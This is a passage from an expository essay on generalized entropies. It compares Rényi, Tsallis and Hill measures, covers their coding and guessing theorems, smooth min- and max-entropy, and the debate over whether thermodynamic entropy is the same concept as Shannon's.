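Let p_max be the largest probability. Σ p^q is at least p_max^q and at most n times that. After we take logarithms and divide by 1 − q, the factor n matters less and less as q grows, so the Rényi entropy approaches −log p_max, the min-entropy. Unless one outcome is certain, Σ p^q shrinks to zero, so the Tsallis entropy T approaches 1/(q − 1), which itself goes to zero. At order 10 the letters have a Tsallis entropy of 0.1110 and four equally likely letters have 0.1111, while the Rényi entropies are 1.11 and 2 bits. The conversion recovers the Rényi entropy at any finite order, but in the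 limit the Tsallis entropy is zero for every distribution.

### Hill numbers

The values so far are in bits, nats or no unit at all, and they are hard to compare. Hill numbers, which take their name from the ecologist Mark Hill, put them on a common scale. The Hill number of order q is

D_q = (Σ p^q)^(1/(1−q)).

The Hill number is the number of equally likely outcomes that would have the same Rényi entropy, R. It equals the exponential of R, or 2 to the power R if R is in bits. At order 1 it is the exponential of Shannon's entropy, the diversity measure from the previous section. A fair die has a Hill number of 6 at every order.

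For the four letters, the Hill number of order 2 is 1/0.344, or 2.91. To the extent that order 2 measures uncertainty, the source is about as uncertain as a choice between three equally likely letters. The Rényi entropy, the Tsallis entropy and Havrda and Charvát's version all give 2.91 when we invert the formula for each.

| Order | Rényi (bits) | Tsallis | Hill number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
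| 1 | 1.75 | 1.213 | 3.36 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 0.656 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.111 | 2.16 |
| Infinity | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The last column falls from 4, the number of letters, to 2, which is one divided by the largest probability. Hill numbers multiply for independent sources, so a pair of independent letters has an order-2 Hill number of 2.91², or about 8.5, out of 16 possible pairs.

### Why different orders can disagree

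A common scale doesn't make the orders agree with each other. Compare four equally likely outcomes with a lottery that has 65 outcomes, one with probability 1/2 and 64 that share the other half equally, so that each has 1/128. The four equal outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits at every order. For the lottery we have:

- **Order 1:** half the time the contribution is 1 bit and half the time it is 7 bits, so the entropy is 4 bits.
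- **Order 2:** the squares sum to 1/4 + 64/16,384, or 0.2539, so the entropy is 1.98 bits.
- **Min-entropy:** the largest probability is 1/2, so the entropy is 1 bit.

The lottery has twice the Shannon entropy of the four equal outcomes but half their min-entropy. The ranking reverses at an order of about 1.975. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* describes the order as a control on the relative weight of rare and common events. At order 1, the 64 rare outcomes contribute 3.5 of the lottery's 4 bits. At order 2, they contribute less than 2% of the sum of squared probabilities.

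The gap can be as large as we like. If the rare half of the lottery is spread over 2^k outcomes instead of 64, Shannon's entropy is 1 + k/2 bits. With k = 1,000 that is 501 bits, while the min-entropy is still 1 bit and the order-2 entropy stays below 2 bits.

Rényi entropies of orders above 1 are closer to one another. Since Σ p^α is at least p_max^α, the Rényi entropy of order α is at most α/(α − 1) times the min-entropy, and it is never below the min-entropy. The factor is 2 at order 2 and 10/9 at order 10. It grows without limit as α falls towards 1, so the min-entropy gives no upper bound on Shannon's entropy. Someone who cares about guessing could use order 2 as a rough substitute for the min-entropy, but Shannon's entropy could be far off.

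Some pairs of distributions get the same ranking at every order. One distribution majorizes another, meaning it is more concentrated, if for every k its k largest probabilities add up to at least as much as the other's. No Rényi entropy of positive order then ranks it as more uncertain, and by the conversion no Tsallis entropy does either. The lottery's sums start at 0.5, 0.508 and 0.516, against 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for the equal outcomes. The lottery's sum is larger at first but smaller by the third step, so neither majorizes the other, and different orders may rank them differently.

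### Wider families

Rényi changed the average and Tsallis changed the way the stages combine, so it is natural to do both. In the 1970s Sharma and Mittal introduced an entropy with two parameters:

S_{r,q} = ((Σ p^q)^((1−r)/(1−q)) − 1) / (1 − r).

The Sharma–Mittal entropy is (D_q^(1−r) − 1) / (1 − r), where D_q is the Hill number of order q. It becomes the Rényi entropy of order q as r approaches 1, the Tsallis entropy when r equals q, and the Shannon entropy as both approach 1. The value of q sets how much rare outcomes count, while r sets only the scale on which the Hill number is reported. The Tsallis entropy uses one parameter for both, which hides that they are separate choices. Because Hill numbers multiply for independent systems, the Sharma–Mittal entropy is pseudo-additive in the same way as the Tsallis entropy, with r in place of q.

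Ilić and Stanković sought the most general result of this kind. They allowed any average of Rényi's type, with escort weights, and any rule for combining the stages that can be obtained by transforming ordinary addition with an increasing function h, where h(0) = 0. Once we fix the unit, the only entropies that meet these conditions are h applied to a Rényi entropy. So loosening both parts of the chain rule produces infinitely many formulas, but each ranks distributions the same way as some Rényi entropy, because h is increasing.

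In 2011, Rudolf Hanel and Stefan Thurner dropped the chain rule without replacing it. They kept Khinchin's other conditions and considered entropies of the form Σ g(p), which sum one function over the outcomes. They sorted these entropies by how fast they grow with W, the number of equally likely outcomes, when W is very large.

Two exponents, c and d, describe how an entropy S(W) grows with the number W of equally likely outcomes. For any fixed positive number λ, the ratio S(λW)/S(W) approaches λ^(1−c) as W grows. Doubling W adds one bit to Shannon's entropy. That bit is negligible next to log W when W is large, so the ratio approaches 1 and c is 1. The Tsallis entropy of order 1/2 is 2(√W − 1), so doubling a large W multiplies it by about √2, and c is 1/2.

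The exponent d describes how the entropy S changes when W is raised to a power. As W grows, the ratio S(W^(1+a))/S(W), multiplied by W^(a(c−1)) to cancel the growth already described by c, approaches (1 + a)^d. Squaring W doubles Shannon's entropy, so d is 1. For the Tsallis entropy of order 1/2, squaring W multiplies the entropy by about √W. The correction cancels this factor, so d is 0.

In this scheme, Shannon's entropy has the exponents (1, 1), and Tsallis entropies of order q between 0 and 1 have (q, 0). A Tsallis entropy of order q above 1 cannot exceed 1/(q − 1) and hardly changes once W is large, so all these orders have the exponents (1, 0). The Rényi entropies fall outside the scheme because each is the logarithm of a sum rather than a sum itself.

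The exponents describe how an entropy behaves as a system grows, but they give little information about how it ranks distributions of a fixed size. For example, Tsallis entropies of order 2 and order 10 belong to the same class, but they rank the 65-outcome lottery and three equally likely outcomes differently. The three outcomes have a Hill number of 3 at both orders. The lottery is more uncertain at order 2, where its Hill number is 3.94, and less uncertain at order 10, where it is 2.16.

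## What is each entropy good for?

The theorems so far start from conditions and arrive at a formula. Other theorems start from a task, such as storing a message or guessing a password, and show that the best possible result depends on one particular entropy. This gives that entropy an operational meaning.

The lottery from the previous section, with one outcome of probability 1/2 and 64 of probability 1/128, makes a good test case because its Rényi entropies range widely, from about 6 bits at order 0 to 1 bit for the min-entropy.

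### Shannon entropy: average code length

Shannon's entropy is the shortest average length a code can have. The reason is that codewords compete for a limited budget. A codeword with l binary digits uses up a share 2^(−l) of all long strings, because that is the fraction of strings that begin with it. If no codeword is the beginning of another, the shares can't overlap, so

Σ 2^(−l) ≤ 1.

This is Kraft's inequality, which *Entropy and Diversity* proves by assigning each codeword of length l an interval of width 2^(−l). Conversely, any list of lengths whose widths add up to at most 1 belongs to some code of this kind. Short codewords use up more of this total, and a one-digit codeword uses half of it.

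Now write r for the share 2^(−l) that each outcome gets. The average length is −Σ p log₂ r, which exceeds the entropy by

D(p‖r) = Σ p log₂(p/r).

This is the KL divergence, the expected log-ratio of p to r under p. It is never negative here, and it is zero only if r equals p for every outcome. So no code can have an average length below the entropy, and the ideal length for an outcome is −log₂ p. The divergence is also the average number of extra digits we use with the wrong code. Shannon's code for our four-letter source has lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3. If we use it for the source with probabilities 2/5, 2/5, 1/10 and 1/10, it averages 1.80 digits, while the entropy is 1.72.

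The lottery has a perfect code, with one digit for the likely outcome and seven for each of the others. It averages 4 digits, the same as the entropy.

Usually −log₂ p isn't a whole number. Rounding it up adds less than one digit, so the best code averages between H and H + 1 digits. The relative overhead can be large when H is small. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits, but each toss needs a whole digit if we encode it separately. Encoding two tosses at a time takes 0.645 digits per toss, and three at a time takes 0.533. Rounding adds less than one digit to a block of any length, so with long enough blocks the average per toss gets as close to the entropy as we like.

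### Rényi entropy: codes that penalise long words

The average codeword length is a good measure of a code if every digit matters equally. But long codewords sometimes do disproportionate harm. Hill, Alajaji and Linder, in *Exact Channel Simulation under Exponential Cost*, give the example of a buffer that can overflow.

For such cases, Campbell (1966), in *Definition of Entropy by Means of a Coding Problem*, used an exponential average of the codeword lengths n:

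L(t) = (1/t) log₂ Σ p 2^(tn).

Campbell's average code length L(t) gives long codewords more weight as t grows. He proved that L(t) can't be smaller than the Rényi entropy of order 1/(1 + t), and that some code always comes within one digit of it.

At t = 1 each extra digit doubles the cost of a codeword, and the order is 1/2. Shannon's code for the lottery then has an average cost of ½ × 2 + ½ × 128 = 65. We can lower the average cost to 44 by giving the likely outcome three digits, 48 of the others six digits and the last 16 seven digits, although this raises the average length from 4 to 4.625 digits. The Rényi entropy of order 1/2 is 5.34 bits, so no code can have an average cost below 2^5.34, or 40.5.

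The ideal length is now −log₂ of the outcome's escort probability (p^α divided by the sum of p^α over all outcomes). Bercher (2011) points out in *Source Coding with Escort Distributions and Rényi Entropy Bounds* that these codes are easy to build, because Huffman's algorithm, the standard method for finding the code with the shortest average length, produces them when given the escort probabilities instead of the real ones. In his example, seven symbols have probabilities from 0.48 to 0.01. At order 0.4, the longest codeword shortens from six digits to four, while the average length rises from 1.95 to 2.24.

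Campbell showed that there is little alternative to an exponential cost. He allowed any increasing cost function and required that the mean lengths add when we encode two independent sources side by side. By the same argument as for the fair coin in the previous section, only a linear or an exponential cost meets this requirement. If we also require that m equally likely outcomes have entropy log m, the minimum mean length is always a Rényi entropy of positive order. A linear cost gives the Shannon entropy.

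Orders above 1 correspond to values of t between −1 and 0. If a connection survives each digit with probability 2^t, an n-digit codeword gets through whole with probability 2^(tn), and minimising L(t) maximises the chance that a message arrives. Bercher mentions this use for messages a sender can transmit only once. As t approaches −1, the best strategy is to give almost no digits to the likeliest outcome and neglect the rest, and the bound becomes the min-entropy.

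### Rényi entropy and min-entropy: guessing

Someone trying to find a password asks "Is it x?" about one candidate after another, starting with the likeliest. Arikan (1996), in *An inequality on guessing and its application to sequential decoding*, proved that with M possible passwords the average number of guesses is at least

2^H / (1 + ln M),

where H is the Rényi entropy of order 1/2. A more general version covers the average of the number of guesses raised to any power ρ, with order 1/(1 + ρ). He used it to bound the work of a decoder that searches for the transmitted message by trying possibilities one at a time.

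The average number of guesses is also at most 2^H. Every password y that we try before x is at least as likely as x, so √(p(y)/p(x)) is at least 1. The sum of these ratios over all passwords y is therefore at least the number of guesses needed to reach x. Averaging this sum over x gives (Σ√p)², which equals 2^H. For the lottery, this bound is 40.5, the same as the minimum coding cost above. The actual average is 17.25 guesses, and Arikan's lower bound is 7.8.

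The gap between the bounds matters less for long passwords. With n independent letters, 2^H becomes 2^(nH), while the factor 1 + ln M grows only in proportion to n. So for our four-letter source, the average work grows by a factor of about 3.66 per letter in the long run. Shannon's entropy would give 3.36, which is too low because the average includes rare passwords that take a very long time to reach.

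An attacker who gets only one guess has a different problem. The best chance of success is the largest probability, or 2 to the power of minus the min-entropy. Compare the lottery with 16 equally likely passwords, which also have a Shannon entropy of 4 bits:

| | Lottery | 16 equal passwords |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest average code length | 4 | 4 |
| Chance that one guess succeeds | 1/2 | 1/16 |
| Chance of success within nine guesses | 9/16 | 9/16 |
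| Average number of guesses | 17.25 | 8.5 |

The two are equivalent for a code designer but not for a password tester. A system that locks after three attempts is much safer with the 16 equally likely passwords than with the lottery. If attackers can guess as often as they like, the lottery takes about twice as long to break on average. So even for passwords, the right entropy depends on how many guesses the attacker gets.

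### Min-entropy: making fair random bits

Cryptographers often need to turn an uneven source of randomness into fair bits for a key. A function of the lottery's outcome can merge outcomes but can't split one, so the value it gives the likely outcome has a probability of at least 1/2. Two fair bits would need four values with probability 1/4 each, so we can get at most one, for instance by writing 0 for the likely outcome and 1 for any other. One bit is also the lottery's min-entropy. If someone relied on the Shannon entropy and made a four-bit key, an attacker could guess it at least half the time.

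The match isn't always exact. Three equally likely outcomes have a min-entropy of 1.58 bits, yet no function of them gives even one perfectly fair bit, because the most even split is 1/3 to 2/3. The general theorem therefore allows a small error ε, the largest we accept in the probability of any event. *On the Randomness of Independent Experiments* (Holenstein and Renner, 2018) gives the loss as at most 2 log₂(1/ε) bits. With an error of one in a thousand, the loss is at most about 20 bits, so 100 bits of min-entropy yield at least 80 nearly fair bits.

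### Order 2: coincidences

Two independent draws of the lottery give the same outcome with probability 0.254. The Rényi entropy of order 2 is minus the logarithm of that probability, and the Tsallis entropy of order 2 is the probability that the draws differ, 0.746.

The Tsallis form is useful in ecology, where p is each species' share of a population. It is then the probability that two randomly chosen individuals belong to different species, which ecologists call the Gini–Simpson index. They can estimate it without knowing how many species exist by comparing pairs in a sample, and even 100 individuals give 4,950 pairs. The Rényi entropy would rank communities identically, but only the Tsallis form equals this probability.

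The index is a poor measure of how many species there are. When the plague from the earlier example wipes out 90% of a million species, the index only falls from 0.999999 to 0.99999, a change almost any survey would miss.

### Coding theorems for the Tsallis entropy

It is harder to say what the Tsallis entropy is good for in coding. The Tsallis entropy converts into the Rényi entropy of the same order, so, as Bercher notes, we can turn Campbell's bound into a Tsallis bound by applying the conversion to both sides, but the result is the same theorem on a different scale.

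Yamano, in *Information Theory based on Non-additive Information Content*, tried to prove a coding theorem specific to the Tsallis entropy. He divided the entropy by Σ p^q, averaged codeword lengths with escort weights, and concluded that the average length can't be less than the normalized entropy. Bercher objected that the proof replaces Kraft's condition on the lengths with a different one.

At order 2, four equally likely letters have an entropy of 0.75/0.25 = 3 in Yamano's version, but an ordinary code needs only two digits per letter, so the bound is false. Yamano restricts q to values between 0 and 1, where the bound holds but can be very weak. At order 1/2, for example, 1,024 equally likely letters have an entropy of 1.94, while any code needs an average of ten digits per letter.

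Other versions also change the definition of length. Chapeau-Blondeau, Delahaies and Rousseau (2011) obtained a Tsallis lower bound for a generalised average coding length, and Suyari, in *On the generalized code tree derived from the generalized Shannon additivity*, obtained one for a generalised code tree. Lavenda (2004), in *Information and coding discrimination of pseudo-additive entropies (PAE)*, argued that such entropies can't support a generalised information theory, partly because the pseudo-additive mean length grows without limit when the longest codewords dominate the average, while the Rényi mean length stays finite.

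Campbell's result explains why the Tsallis case is difficult. When we write two messages one after the other, their lengths add, and any mean length that preserves this additivity leads to a Rényi entropy. A separate theorem for Tsallis entropy has to give up additive lengths, and I know of no practical coding problem that requires this.

### Why Shannon's entropy takes over for long sequences

The entropies differ greatly for one draw of the lottery. For long sequences of independent draws, most of the difference disappears if we ignore very unlikely sequences.

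Suppose we draw n times and the likely outcome comes up z times. The sequence has probability 2^(−z) × 2^(−7(n−z)), and minus the logarithm of that is 7n − 6z bits. In a long sequence z is almost always close to n/2, so the result is close to 4n, which is n times the Shannon entropy. For 10,000 draws, the mean is 40,000 bits and the standard deviation is 300. Nearly all the probability therefore belongs to roughly 2^(4n) sequences, each with a probability of about 2^(−4n). This is the asymptotic equipartition property.

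Equally likely outcomes have the same Rényi entropy at every order, so the orders can disagree only because of sequences outside this typical group or small differences in probability within it. The min-entropy depends only on the likeliest sequence, in which the likely outcome comes up every time. For n draws, that sequence has probability 2^(−n), so the min-entropy is 1 bit per draw at any length, even though nobody will ever see that sequence in 10,000 draws.

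Smoothing removes this effect. We choose a small tolerance ε and may change the probabilities by up to ε in total before calculating the entropy. The smooth min-entropy is the largest min-entropy we can reach this way, and the smooth max-entropy is the smallest entropy of order 0. According to Holenstein and Renner, for a single use of the source, the smooth min-entropy is the number of nearly fair bits we can extract, and the smooth max-entropy is the number of binary digits we need to store the outcome if the storage may fail with probability ε, both up to a small correction.

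With a tolerance of 0.001, the lottery gives these values per draw:

| Draws | Smooth min-entropy (at least) | Smooth max-entropy (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.99 | 4.01 |

Both smooth entropies approach Shannon's 4 bits per draw as the number of draws grows. Holenstein and Renner proved a bound on the gap for any sequence of independent draws. For 65 outcomes, 10,000 draws and the same tolerance, the smooth min-entropy is at most 0.27 bits per draw below Shannon's, and the smooth max-entropy is at most 0.27 bits per draw above it. They also showed that the bound is almost as tight as possible, using lotteries like this one, with half the probability on one outcome and the rest shared equally.

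*A Framework for Non-Asymptotic Quantum Information Theory* (2012) sketches another proof of the result, using the unsmoothed Rényi entropies. For any order α above 1, the smooth min-entropy is at least the Rényi entropy minus log₂(1/ε)/(α − 1). The Rényi entropy grows in proportion to n while the correction stays fixed, so the correction per draw shrinks to zero. We can then let α approach 1, where the Rényi entropy becomes Shannon's. For 10,000 draws of the lottery, order 1.02 gives 3.94 bits per draw minus a correction of 0.05, or 3.89. A similar argument with orders below 1 works for the smooth max-entropy.

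*Smooth Rényi Entropy of Ergodic Quantum Information Sources* (2007) extends the limit to draws that aren't independent, as long as the source is ergodic, meaning that long-run frequencies in a single message match the probabilities.

A fixed tolerance, such as the 0.001 in the table, is enough for these two entropies to approach Shannon's, but it lowers an average. *Asymptotic Expansions of Smooth Rényi Entropies and Their Applications* (2020) shows that leaving a fixed share ε of the cases out of the average of a long sum multiplies its leading term by 1 − ε. For instance, a code that may fail on 1% of messages can use almost no digits for them, which cuts its average length by about 1% however long the messages are. This reduction disappears only if the tolerance shrinks to zero.

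Shannon's entropy is central to problems with many repetitions where rare failures are acceptable. The other entropies are needed when there are few repetitions or when a rare case is too serious to ignore. For example, the average number of guesses needed to find a password grows with its length at the rate given by the entropy of order 1/2, because the attacker in Arikan's theorem never gives up on a rare password. If the attacker may give up on a vanishing share of the passwords, the rate for the rest drops to Shannon's. Campbell's exponential cost also requires an entropy other than Shannon's, even when the length is large.

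Cryptography often falls into the second group. A hundred draws of the lottery have a Shannon entropy of 400 bits, but by Holenstein and Renner's theorem, the longest nearly fair key they can yield with an error of 0.002 has between about 290 and 317 bits. Weilenmann, Kraemer and colleagues (2017) found in *Axiomatic relation between thermodynamic and information-theoretic entropies* that the min-entropy and max-entropy also have counterparts in the thermodynamics of systems out of equilibrium.

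## Is thermodynamic entropy the same concept as Shannon's?

Clausius's entropy and Shannon's can give the same number. When the mole of gas doubled its volume, its thermodynamic entropy rose by 5.76 joules per kelvin. In Shannon's terms, locating each molecule now takes one more bit. Each bit corresponds to k ln 2 of thermodynamic entropy, so one bit for every molecule in the mole also comes to 5.76 joules per kelvin.

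Physicists disagree about what this agreement means. Faist (2016), in *Quantum Coarse-Graining*, calls thermodynamic entropy "none other than the information entropy" that describes our ignorance of the microscopic state. Kish and Ferry (2017), in *Information entropy and thermal entropy*, say the two are different kinds of thing. They also retell the story that John von Neumann suggested the name to Shannon partly because nobody understands entropy very well, so Shannon would have an advantage in any discussion. If the story is true, the shared name is poor evidence of a shared concept.

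### Jaynes and the most likely distribution

In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed treating statistical mechanics as a method of inference. If we know only some averages for a system, such as its average energy, we should give its states the probabilities that have the highest Shannon entropy and still fit those averages. If we chose any others, we would be assuming something we don't know.

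*Foundations of entropy in complex systems* uses dice to show why this works. Suppose we know only that five throws averaged 3.8. They might have been 6, 5, 4, 3 and 1, which can come in 120 different orders, or four 4s and a 3, which can come in only five. The first set is therefore 24 times as likely as the second. With more throws such ratios grow exponentially, and almost every sequence with the right average has nearly the same frequencies, those with the highest Shannon entropy.

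For a body whose average energy we know, the same method leads to Clausius's definition. Let E be the energy of each state. The probabilities with the highest entropy are

p = e^(−βE) / Z,

where the average energy fixes β, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now let in a little heat dQ without changing the energies of the states. The probabilities shift by small amounts dp, so dQ = Σ E dp. Shannon's entropy in nats changes by −Σ ln p dp. Since −ln p = βE + ln Z, and the shifts add up to zero, this change is β Σ E dp, or β dQ. For a body at temperature T, β is 1/kT, so

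k dH = dQ/T.

This is a strong argument that the two concepts are related, but the principle of inference isn't enough to choose between H and e^H, because maximising either gives exactly the same probabilities. If e^H were the entropy, the heat dQ would change it by e^H β dQ, so e^H β would take the place of β. The choice depends on the physical fact that two bodies in contact settle at the same β but generally not at the same e^H β. Only H therefore goes with the temperature that a thermometer measures.

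The principle doesn't require Shannon's entropy, even allowing for such a change of scale. Shore and Johnson listed conditions for consistent inference, such as getting the same result whether independent systems are treated separately or together. Uffink showed that their conditions allow any increasing function of a Hill number of any positive order. Shannon's entropy follows if we also require that two systems come out statistically independent whenever our information about each is separate. Physicists dispute that extra condition for strongly correlated systems.

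### Landauer and the cost of erasing a bit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of memory in surroundings at temperature T must give off at least kT ln 2 of heat. At 300 kelvin this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A box holding a single molecule can serve as the memory, with the left half standing for 0 and the right half for 1. To reset it to 0 without checking which half the molecule is in, we remove the partition and slowly push a piston in from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half. This is the reverse of the gas's expansion, so heat leaves the box instead of entering it. The mole of gas took in about 1,729 joules at 300 kelvin, and the box gives off one molecule's share of that, 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

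Faist's thesis starts from Landauer's principle, but his general result uses a different entropy. For a memory whose states all have the same energy, he finds that the max-entropy (the Rényi entropy of order 0) gives the minimum work needed to reset it. Suppose the memory holds the outcome of the lottery with 65 outcomes, which has a Shannon entropy of 4 bits. A single reset that must never fail requires work equivalent to log₂ 65 = 6.02 bits, or 1.7 × 10⁻²⁰ joules at 300 kelvin. The work per outcome falls to the Shannon value, 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, only when we reset a long series together and accept a small risk of failure.

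Kish and Ferry reject Landauer's principle, though they acknowledge that most of the literature takes it for granted. They also question its relevance. A switch that fails with probability ε has to dissipate about kT ln(1/ε), which falls to Landauer's limit of kT ln 2 only when ε is 1/2 and the memory holds pure noise. With one error in a million, the switch dissipates 13.8 kT, about 20 times that limit. This makes the limit less useful to engineers but doesn't refute it, since a real device may dissipate more than the minimum.

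Even if Landauer was right, his principle applies to information stored in a physical memory at some temperature. Our four-letter source has an entropy of 1.75 bits per letter whether the letters are in ink or on magnetic tape, while the thermodynamic entropies of the ink and the tape differ enormously. The principle links the two quantities by giving the entropy that erasing the letters adds to the surroundings, but it doesn't make them the same quantity.

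### Do the critics show that the two entropies differ?

Attard (2024), in *Information vs Thermodynamic Entropy*, objects that Shannon's formula omits part of the entropy. He gives every microscopic state a weight and defines the thermodynamic entropy as k times the logarithm of the total weight. In an isolated system, all weights are equal and the two entropies agree. When the system can exchange energy with a heat bath, the weights are unequal, and Shannon's formula leaves out the average entropy of the individual states.

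If a system has two states with weights 1 and 1/2, the total weight is 1.5, and Attard's entropy is k ln 1.5, or 0.405k. The probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, so Shannon's formula gives 0.637k. By Attard's own equations, the difference of about 0.231k is the entropy the bath loses by supplying the system with energy. His calculation therefore supports Shannon's formula for the system itself, whose thermodynamic entropy is 0.637k. The 0.405k also includes the change in the bath's entropy.

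He also calls it folly to look for equilibrium by maximising only part of the total entropy. But Jaynes's method holds the average energy fixed, and the bath's entropy depends only on that average, so maximising the system's entropy also maximises the total.

Attard also argues that thermodynamic entropy doesn't obey the chain rule. The die from the second section is a counterexample. Its six faces are equally likely, so its entropy is k ln 6 by his definition too, and that value splits into two stages as the chain rule requires.

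Attard's argument about the second law is stronger. A message doesn't tend towards uniformity as it goes on, and he remarks that the uncertainty in his own paper is about the same at the end as at the beginning. He concludes only that we can't assume a property of one entropy holds for the other, not that either is wrong. Shannon's formula applies to letters, species and passwords, and most of these have no second law.

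Kish and Ferry mainly object that information entropy depends on the instrument. A voltmeter that reports eight binary digits leaves us more uncertain about its next reading than one that reports only plus or minus, although the circuit is the same. Counting molecular states more finely also raises thermal entropy, but only by a constant, which cancels when we calculate a change. For example, doubling a gas's volume doubles the number of places for each molecule, however small we make the places. This difference matters in practice, but it seems to lie less in the two formulas than in the fact that thermodynamics has a fixed question, while anyone using Shannon's entropy has to choose one.

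Kish and Ferry support their view with a measurement that uses very little energy. A capacitor at room temperature carries a tiny, fluctuating voltage. A voltmeter whose capacitance is a hundred times smaller can show whether the voltage is positive, which is one bit, while drawing only about kT/100 of energy. This raises the circuit's entropy by about k/100. Léon Brillouin had claimed that gaining a bit must increase thermal entropy by at least k ln 2, or about 0.69k, and Kish and Ferry conclude that he was wrong.

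But k/100 is the entropy increase in the circuit alone. The voltmeter must switch some component to record the sign, and Kish and Ferry's analysis allows for the full k ln 2 in the voltmeter. As they present it, Brillouin's claim was about the whole closed system, so the experiment only shows that the entropy need not appear in the object we measure.

### Entropy from what can be reached

We can also compare the entropies by asking whether one construction produces both. Lieb and Yngvason's *The Mathematical Structure of the Second Law of Thermodynamics* summarises a derivation of thermodynamic entropy that doesn't use probabilities or presuppose heat or temperature.

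Thermodynamic entropy can be defined from a relation between equilibrium states. A state Y is adiabatically accessible from X if some process turns X into Y and changes nothing in the surroundings except the height of a weight. For example, a falling weight can drive a paddle that churns and warms a gas in an insulated box. No such process can cool the gas back to its first state and lift the weight. *Second law of thermodynamics in non-extensive systems* (2015) points out that the process doesn't have to be slow or stay near equilibrium.

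Lieb and Yngvason assume six things about this relation:

1. Every state is accessible from itself.
2. If Y is accessible from X, and Z from Y, then Z is accessible from X.
3. If two changes are possible separately, they are possible side by side.
4. A change that is possible for one amount of a substance is possible for any other amount.
5. Dividing a body into parts and putting them back together makes no difference.
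6. If a change is possible with the help of an arbitrarily small amount of something else, it is possible without that help.

Lieb and Yngvason also need the comparison hypothesis, which holds that for any two states of the same system, at least one is accessible from the other. According to *The Physics and Mathematics of the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, an entropy function exists exactly when the six axioms and this hypothesis hold. The hypothesis isn't physically obvious, and they derive it from further axioms about thermodynamic systems. *Bluff your way in the second law of thermodynamics* counts fifteen axioms in the full treatment.

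To define the entropy of a state X, we choose two reference states. The entropy is the largest share of the material that can start in the second state, with the rest in the first, if we want to turn all of it into X. For example, the first reference state could be a mole of our gas in volume V, the second a mole at the same temperature in volume 4V, and X a mole in volume 2V.

Half the material can start in each reference state, giving half a mole in volume V/2 and half a mole in volume 2V. The first half expands slowly to V, and the work it does compresses the second half to V. The first half absorbs exactly the heat that the second gives off. Side by side, the two halves make one mole in volume 2V.

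No larger share of the second reference works, so X has an entropy of 1/2 on a scale where the references have 0 and 1. In the usual units the references differ by R ln 4, and half of that is R ln 2, the same value as before. Lieb and Yngvason prove that this function adds up over separate bodies, that it is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, and that Y is accessible from X exactly when Y's entropy is at least as high as X's.

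### The same construction for probability distributions

Weilenmann and colleagues applied this construction to microscopic quantum states. For these, Shannon's entropy is replaced by the von Neumann entropy, which is Shannon's formula applied to the eigenvalues of the state. The eigenvalues are a list of probabilities, so we can follow the argument with ordinary probability distributions.

In their version, an adiabatic process may bring in an auxiliary system whose possible states are all equally likely, rearrange everything reversibly with the help of a weight, and then remove the auxiliary system in its original condition. They prove that such a process can turn one distribution into another exactly when the first majorizes the second. Accessibility is therefore majorization, and change runs from concentrated distributions to more even ones.

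Weilenmann and colleagues define equilibrium states as the flat distributions, in which all possible outcomes are equally likely. One flat distribution can become another exactly when the second has at least as many possible outcomes, so any two are comparable. They show that the six axioms also hold.

We can take a certain outcome and a fair coin as the reference states. The certain outcome has zero entropy, so the entropy of a state is the number of fair coins it is equivalent to. Eight equally likely outcomes are equivalent to three coins. Three equally likely outcomes are equivalent to log₂ 3 coins, or about 1.585, which we find by comparing large collections of each, as in Shannon's proof. In general, a flat distribution over r outcomes has entropy log₂ r, which is also its Shannon entropy.

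An uneven distribution may not be comparable with the flat ones, so the construction gives two bounds for it. The lower bound comes from the most uncertain flat distribution that can become the state, and the upper bound from the least uncertain one that the state can become. The lottery has one outcome with probability 1/2, so no flat distribution with more than two outcomes can turn into it, and its lower bound is 1 bit. It has 65 possible outcomes, so it can't turn into a flat distribution with fewer, and its upper bound is 6.02 bits. The lower bound is the min-entropy, which measures how easily one guess succeeds, and the upper bound is the max-entropy. Weilenmann and colleagues prove that the bounds equal these two entropies for every state.

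The lottery's Shannon entropy of 4 bits lies between the bounds, but nothing in the construction selects it. All the Rényi entropies equal log₂ r on a flat distribution over r states, so the unique entropy in the theorem could equally be called the min-entropy, the entropy of order 2 or the von Neumann entropy. The theorem shows that Lieb and Yngvason's construction gives Boltzmann's logarithm of the number of arrangements when applied to equally likely states. This is a real connection between thermodynamics and information theory, but it is weaker than a derivation of −Σ p log p.

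Weilenmann and colleagues' choice of flat states as the "equilibrium" states is also open to question. They used flat states because these can be scaled and compared as the axioms require, and they took the term "equilibrium" from Lieb and Yngvason. They also assume that systems have finitely many states and are independent before they interact. They expected a smoothed version of majorization to give the smooth entropies, but left this for later work.

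*Foundations of entropy in complex systems* gives general conditions under which Boltzmann's entropy fits Lieb and Yngvason's axioms. Accessibility must order states by their number of arrangements, W. The W of a combined system must be the product of the Ws of its separate parts, and λ times as much material must have W^λ arrangements. Strongly correlated systems may break the last two conditions.

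Weilenmann and colleagues also let the system exchange heat with a bath. The states at the bath's temperature then serve as the equilibrium states, and the unique function becomes the free energy, which determines how much work we can get. Other states again have two values, one for the work we can extract from the state and one for the work we need to prepare it.

If we store the lottery in a memory with 65 states of equal energy at 300 kelvin, we can extract no work with certainty from a single copy, because every state is possible. Preparing a copy takes 5.02 bits' worth of work, or 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. For a large number of copies, the work needed to prepare each copy and the work we can extract from it both approach 2.02 bits, or 5.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is log₂ 65 minus the Shannon entropy. So Shannon's entropy does determine the work per copy in large collections, where the difference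 between preparing and extracting disappears.

Clausius's entropy may have no single successor for small systems. *Generalized Entropies* (2012) suggests that a task-based approach could produce as many entropies as there are tasks.

### Changes with the help of a catalyst

In Lieb and Yngvason's framework, an equilibrium system that comes out unchanged can't enable a change that would be impossible without it. A system with an uneven distribution can enable such a change and still come out unchanged. Any system that takes part in a change and returns with its original distribution is called a catalyst, as in chemistry.

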